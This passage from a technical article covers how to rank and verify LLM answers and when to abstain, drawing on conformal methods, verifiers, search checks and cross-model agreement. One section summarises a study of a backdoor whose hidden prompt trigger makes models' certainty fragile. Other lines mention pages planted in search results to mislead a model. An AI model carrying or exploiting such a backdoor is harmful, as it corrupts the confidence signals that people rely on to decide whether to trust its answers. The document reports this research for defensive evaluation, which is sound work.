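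A program could score the candidates again with the page removed. In this example, 1932 would then score highest whenever it was among the candidates, which happens in 41% of sets of five. But this rule would also reject an accurate page that corrected an error the model had learned or reported a change since its training. A large difference between the two scores is therefore a reason to check the page, but it doesn't prove that the page is false.

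### Tampering with the model's certainty

Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty is Fragile*, tested an attack that changes a model's certainty but not its top answer. They tampered with four open-weight models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The models behaved normally until a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The probabilities then spread across the options, but the original answer stayed slightly ahead.

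With the simplest trigger, the attack succeeded on 100% of test questions for three models and 97.2% for the fourth, Yi-34B. On medical exam questions, which were not in the tampering data, the rate dropped to 57.2% for Mistral-7B but stayed high for the others. These rates don't show how large the effect was, because Zeng and colleagues counted any rise in uncertainty, however small, as a success.

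The attack lowers certainty, so it wouldn't make a wrong answer look reliable. It could still harm CRR more than a system that always takes the most probable answer would be harmed. If six options have nearly equal probabilities, sampling returns the original answer only about one time in six. The candidates then disagree almost at random, and their token probabilities are too similar to rank them reliably.

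Zeng and colleagues measured token probabilities, not stated confidence, and they didn't attack a system that ranks several answers. Their results therefore don't show how often ranking would return a worse answer. They also didn't try to raise a model's certainty in a wrong answer, which would be a greater danger to CRR.

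## Declining to answer and checking outside evidence

Ranking always returns an answer, even if every candidate is wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn, so any ranking of these candidates would return a wrong date. A system can avoid such errors by declining to answer or by using information from outside the model.

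### Ranking first, then applying a threshold

The simplest addition is to rank the candidates as usual and return the top one only if its score passes a threshold. In this hypothetical example, someone has graded the top candidate for each of 100 questions:

| Top candidate's score | Questions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 40 | 37 | 3 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 18 | 7 |
| Below 0.7 | 35 | 10 | 25 |

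Two possible thresholds then give these results:

| Rule | Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 65 | 35 | 35% |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 65 | 55 | 10 | 15% |
| Threshold of 0.9 | 40 | 37 | 3 | 7.5% |

The lower threshold removes 25 errors and loses 10 right answers, which is a good trade for most purposes. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes only 7 more errors and loses 18 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 2.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

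Certainty scores are better at comparing answers to different questions, which a threshold requires, than at comparing answers to the same question. Even semantic entropy, which can't rank candidates, can help decide whether to return the selected answer. A system can therefore pick an answer by majority vote and use another score for the threshold.

Developers should use top-ranked answers to set the certainty threshold below which the system declines to answer. The highest of ten scores is usually higher than the score of a single sample, even when the answer is wrong, so a threshold chosen for single samples would let through too many errors.

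Bouchard and Chauhan measured the effect of an agreement-score threshold on Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model. On the factual questions in NQ-Open, 28% of all its answers were right, compared with 63% of those scoring above 0.6. More than a third of the answers above the threshold were still wrong.

A stricter threshold doesn't always help. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that many of Qwen3-4B's answers to trivia questions, including wrong ones, had a semantic entropy of almost zero. No threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones when their scores are the same. With Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, filtering by entropy couldn't bring the share of wrong answers below 15% unless the model declined nearly every question. Adding a probe of the model's hidden states lowered this limit.

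### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sample several responses, count how many other responses match each one, and select the response with the most matches. The system abstains if the selected response's count is below a threshold λ.

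To choose λ, a developer grades the selected responses to n calibration questions and takes the lowest value for which

(W + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where W is the number of wrong responses that pass the threshold and α is the highest acceptable error rate. With 100 calibration questions and α = 10%, at most nine wrong responses may pass. The threshold of 0.7 in the example lets through ten, so it narrowly fails.

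The probability that the system answers a new question wrongly is guaranteed to be at most α, averaged over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. This probability counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. A system that declined 90% of questions and answered all the others wrongly would therefore satisfy a limit of 10%.

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new question are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, users have to ask the same kinds of questions as the calibration set contains. A new topic or a planted page in the search results can break this assumption.

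Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used Google's Gemini Pro to test a version that takes less compute and counts how many of ten samples match the greedy answer. One test asked when a person could have visited a place, given where others had seen them during the day. With α = 10% and 3,200 calibration questions, the system declined 11% of the questions and answered 6.5% wrongly. With log-probability as the score instead of the match count, it declined 22% and answered 8.4% wrongly. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores did about equally well.

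Users may care more about the share of wrong answers among those they receive. COIN, a method described in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), limits this share with high probability. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates how much such a limit must cost. If a model is wrong on a share μ of all questions, any method that keeps the share of wrong answers at or below α has to decline at least

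(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions, even with a perfect score. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters averaged 44% wrong on TriviaQA and 80% on NQ-Open. To reach a 10% error rate, they would have to decline at least 38% and 78% of the questions.

With real scores, a model has to abstain more often than this, and the developer also needs enough data to show that a threshold works. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, the best of three statistical tests could certify a threshold for only 80 of them.

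Kotte also tested thresholds on datasets other than the ones used to set them. In 16 of these transfers, the model's error rate was above the target, and the systems missed the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold during use didn't fix this. A monitor that was given the right answer after every question correctly certified none of the 16, but few services get such complete feedback. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) proposes a method that learns a threshold from partial feedback under adversarial conditions.

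### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because of how developers train and test them. Some guessing starts in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has rarely seen. Under simplified assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the pretrained model should give a false answer to at least 20% of birthday questions.

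Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most benchmarks discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only help. Nine of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gets more than three quarters wrong. It is still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

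They propose stating a confidence target t in each question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives the second penalty as 2, which is a mistake.) Applied to the 100 questions above, these penalties give the following total scores:

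| Penalty for a wrong answer | Always answer | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 55 | 37 |
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 34 |
| 3 | −40 | 25 | 28 |
| 9 | −250 | −35 | 10 |

Ordinary accuracy, in the first row, makes abstention look harmful. The net score in Artificial Analysis's benchmark corresponds to the second row because it subtracts one point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, cites Kalai and colleagues' argument.

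The 2026 paper tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, this method reduced errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated a penalty, the method scored better than a single answer for every model and penalty.

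When the stated penalty was zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, and this also scored higher than giving a single answer. Choosing between samples by self-assessment therefore improved factual accuracy even in these much stronger models. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models' single answers scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher.

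### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating a target in the prompt works only if the model applies it. The four models in the SimpleQA test abstained more as the target rose, but smaller models may not. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but instead lowered it by 0.8 percentage points.

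In a separate test, the prompt stated the probability that a candidate answer was correct, so the model only had to compare that number with the stated threshold. The threshold still made almost no difference to whether the model gave the answer, so the problem wasn't simply that models misjudged their own chances.

Prompt wording also affects how often larger models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the stated threshold reached 80%. Of 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%, where the model should almost always abstain.

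A program outside the model can apply the threshold more predictably, because raising the threshold never produces more answers. Moon tried this with P(True), recalibrated on graded answers. This method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at t = 0.5 when the calibration answers came from the test questions. When it was calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, another set of factual questions, it did worse than the instruction at t = 0.75.

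### Trained verifiers

A verifier is a model trained on graded answers to estimate whether a new answer is right. A system can score every candidate with it and return the highest-scoring one, as CRR does with a certainty score. Reward models can also score candidates, but they often learn from people's preferences between answers, so they may favour an answer that is persuasive but false.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared a verifier with P(True) on the same answers from Qwen3-14B. The verifier was a copy of Qwen with a small set of additional trained parameters. Its training data were 8,000 graded answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. Both scores were recalibrated on other TriviaQA questions, and the system returned an answer only if its estimated probability of being right was above the threshold. The percentages were:

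| Test and threshold | P(True): questions answered | P(True): answers wrong | Verifier: questions answered | Verifier: answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40 | 23 | 41 | 16 |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1 | 0 | 21 | 11 |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21 | 63 | 15 | 46 |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2 | 100 | 4 | 34 |

On TriviaQA, the verifier was clearly better than P(True). At the lower threshold, it answered about as many questions with fewer errors. At the higher threshold, it still answered a fifth of the questions, while P(True) accepted only two answers out of 2,000. Rescaling P(True) with the same 8,000 grades brought no improvement, so the verifier's gain came from learning a better score.

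Neither score was reliable on NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than about 35% of the answers should have been wrong, but the verifier's error rate was 46%. On average across the two thresholds, declining every question would have scored better.

The true error rates are probably lower, because the automatic grader accepted only exact matches. In a review of 150 responses, 40 of the 62 that the grader had marked wrong were right. Correcting those grades hardly changed the verifier's advantage on TriviaQA.

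This experiment shows that a verifier can be better than a certainty score at deciding whether to answer. It used one candidate per question, so it didn't test whether a verifier is also better at choosing among several candidates.

### Searching for evidence

A verifier can learn which answers tend to be wrong, but it may not know the missing fact. A search can supply it. To check a set of candidates, a program can:

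1. Split each candidate into separate claims.
2. Search a trusted source for passages about each claim.
3. Use an NLI model or a language model to judge whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. Return the candidate with the best-supported claims, or abstain if none has enough support.

Suppose all five candidates say the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1930. Every agreement score will be high, but an encyclopedia entry that gives 1932 contradicts them all. The program can then abstain, or add the entry to the prompt and sample again. The new samples may include the right answer, so pass@N for the original candidates no longer limits the result.

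Scoring answers by their number of supported claims favours long answers, while scoring by the share of claims that are supported favours short ones that say very little. Treating a claim as an error because no supporting passage was found would also reject true but obscure facts.

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, training with Wikipedia checks reduced false claims more than training with certainty scores did. This is the best evidence here that outside information can rank samples better than certainty. However, the final test also used Wikipedia, which may have favoured the Wikipedia checks, and the experiments didn't rank candidates at the time of answering.

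Kalai and colleagues note that search has reduced hallucination in several studies but doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful. It may also not prevent mistakes in counting or calculation. Search results are only as reliable as their sources, so the check should not rely on the same pages that the model used to write its candidate answers.

### Agreement between different models

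A second model may correctly answer a question that the first gets wrong. A system can run both models and answer only if they agree. Suppose each model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, both are wrong on 12 of the 100, and they give the same wrong answer on 8 of those 12. They agree on 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the system answers 80 questions and gets 10% of them wrong, half the error rate of either model alone.

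If the two models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only about 4 questions, and at most 6% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the overlap in errors by counting how often both models give the same wrong answer, out of the cases in which at least one is wrong. In this example, that is 8 out of 28, or 29%.

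Real models can overlap much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99% of the time, although the paper found no public evidence of a direct link between them. Their shared errors made up about 22% of all questions. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong, so replacing a weak second model with a stronger one may make its errors less independent of the first model's.

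Adding models doesn't remove every shared error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. All of them got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. The answer key may be wrong for some of these questions, but voting provides no way to distinguish those cases from shared misconceptions.

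A second model can also judge the first one's answers instead of answering independently. This worked poorly in Bouchard and Chauhan's tests with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. When Gemini answered simple maths problems, the better of two judges, one of which was a different model, had an AUROC of only 0.51, compared with 0.88 for the best agreement score. Current models are much better at maths, so they should also be better judges.

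### Costs and errors made with certainty

These additions differ in what they cost and in whether they can catch an error that every candidate repeats:

| Addition | Extra work for each question | What the developer needs | Can catch a repeated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on token probabilities | Almost none | Token probabilities and graded answers | No |
| Threshold on agreement | Comparisons between candidates | Graded answers | No |
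| Trained verifier | One scoring call per candidate | Many graded answers and a model to train | Sometimes |
| Evidence check | A search and a comparison for each claim | A reliable, independent source | Yes, if the source covers the claim |
| Second model | At least one more answer | Access to another model | Only if it doesn't share the error |

The number of model calls and searches depends on the design. With 11 responses, comparing every pair takes 55 calls to a language model. Comparing one main answer with the other ten takes ten calls, or one if the prompt lists them all, as in one version by Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues. Checking evidence for five candidates with eight claims each could need 40 searches, although many claims will be duplicates. Checking only the top candidate would take eight searches but could miss a better answer lower in the ranking.

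Training a verifier can be quick once the grades exist. Terven and colleagues' three training runs took less than two hours in total on one computer. Producing the grades can take much longer if people have to write or check them.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. Abstaining doesn't prevent errors the model makes with certainty, a limitation Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. Their guarantee still holds because the calibration questions include such errors, but the system may have to withhold many correct answers to stay within the error limit. If a wrong answer has the highest possible certainty score, a threshold can block it only by declining every question.
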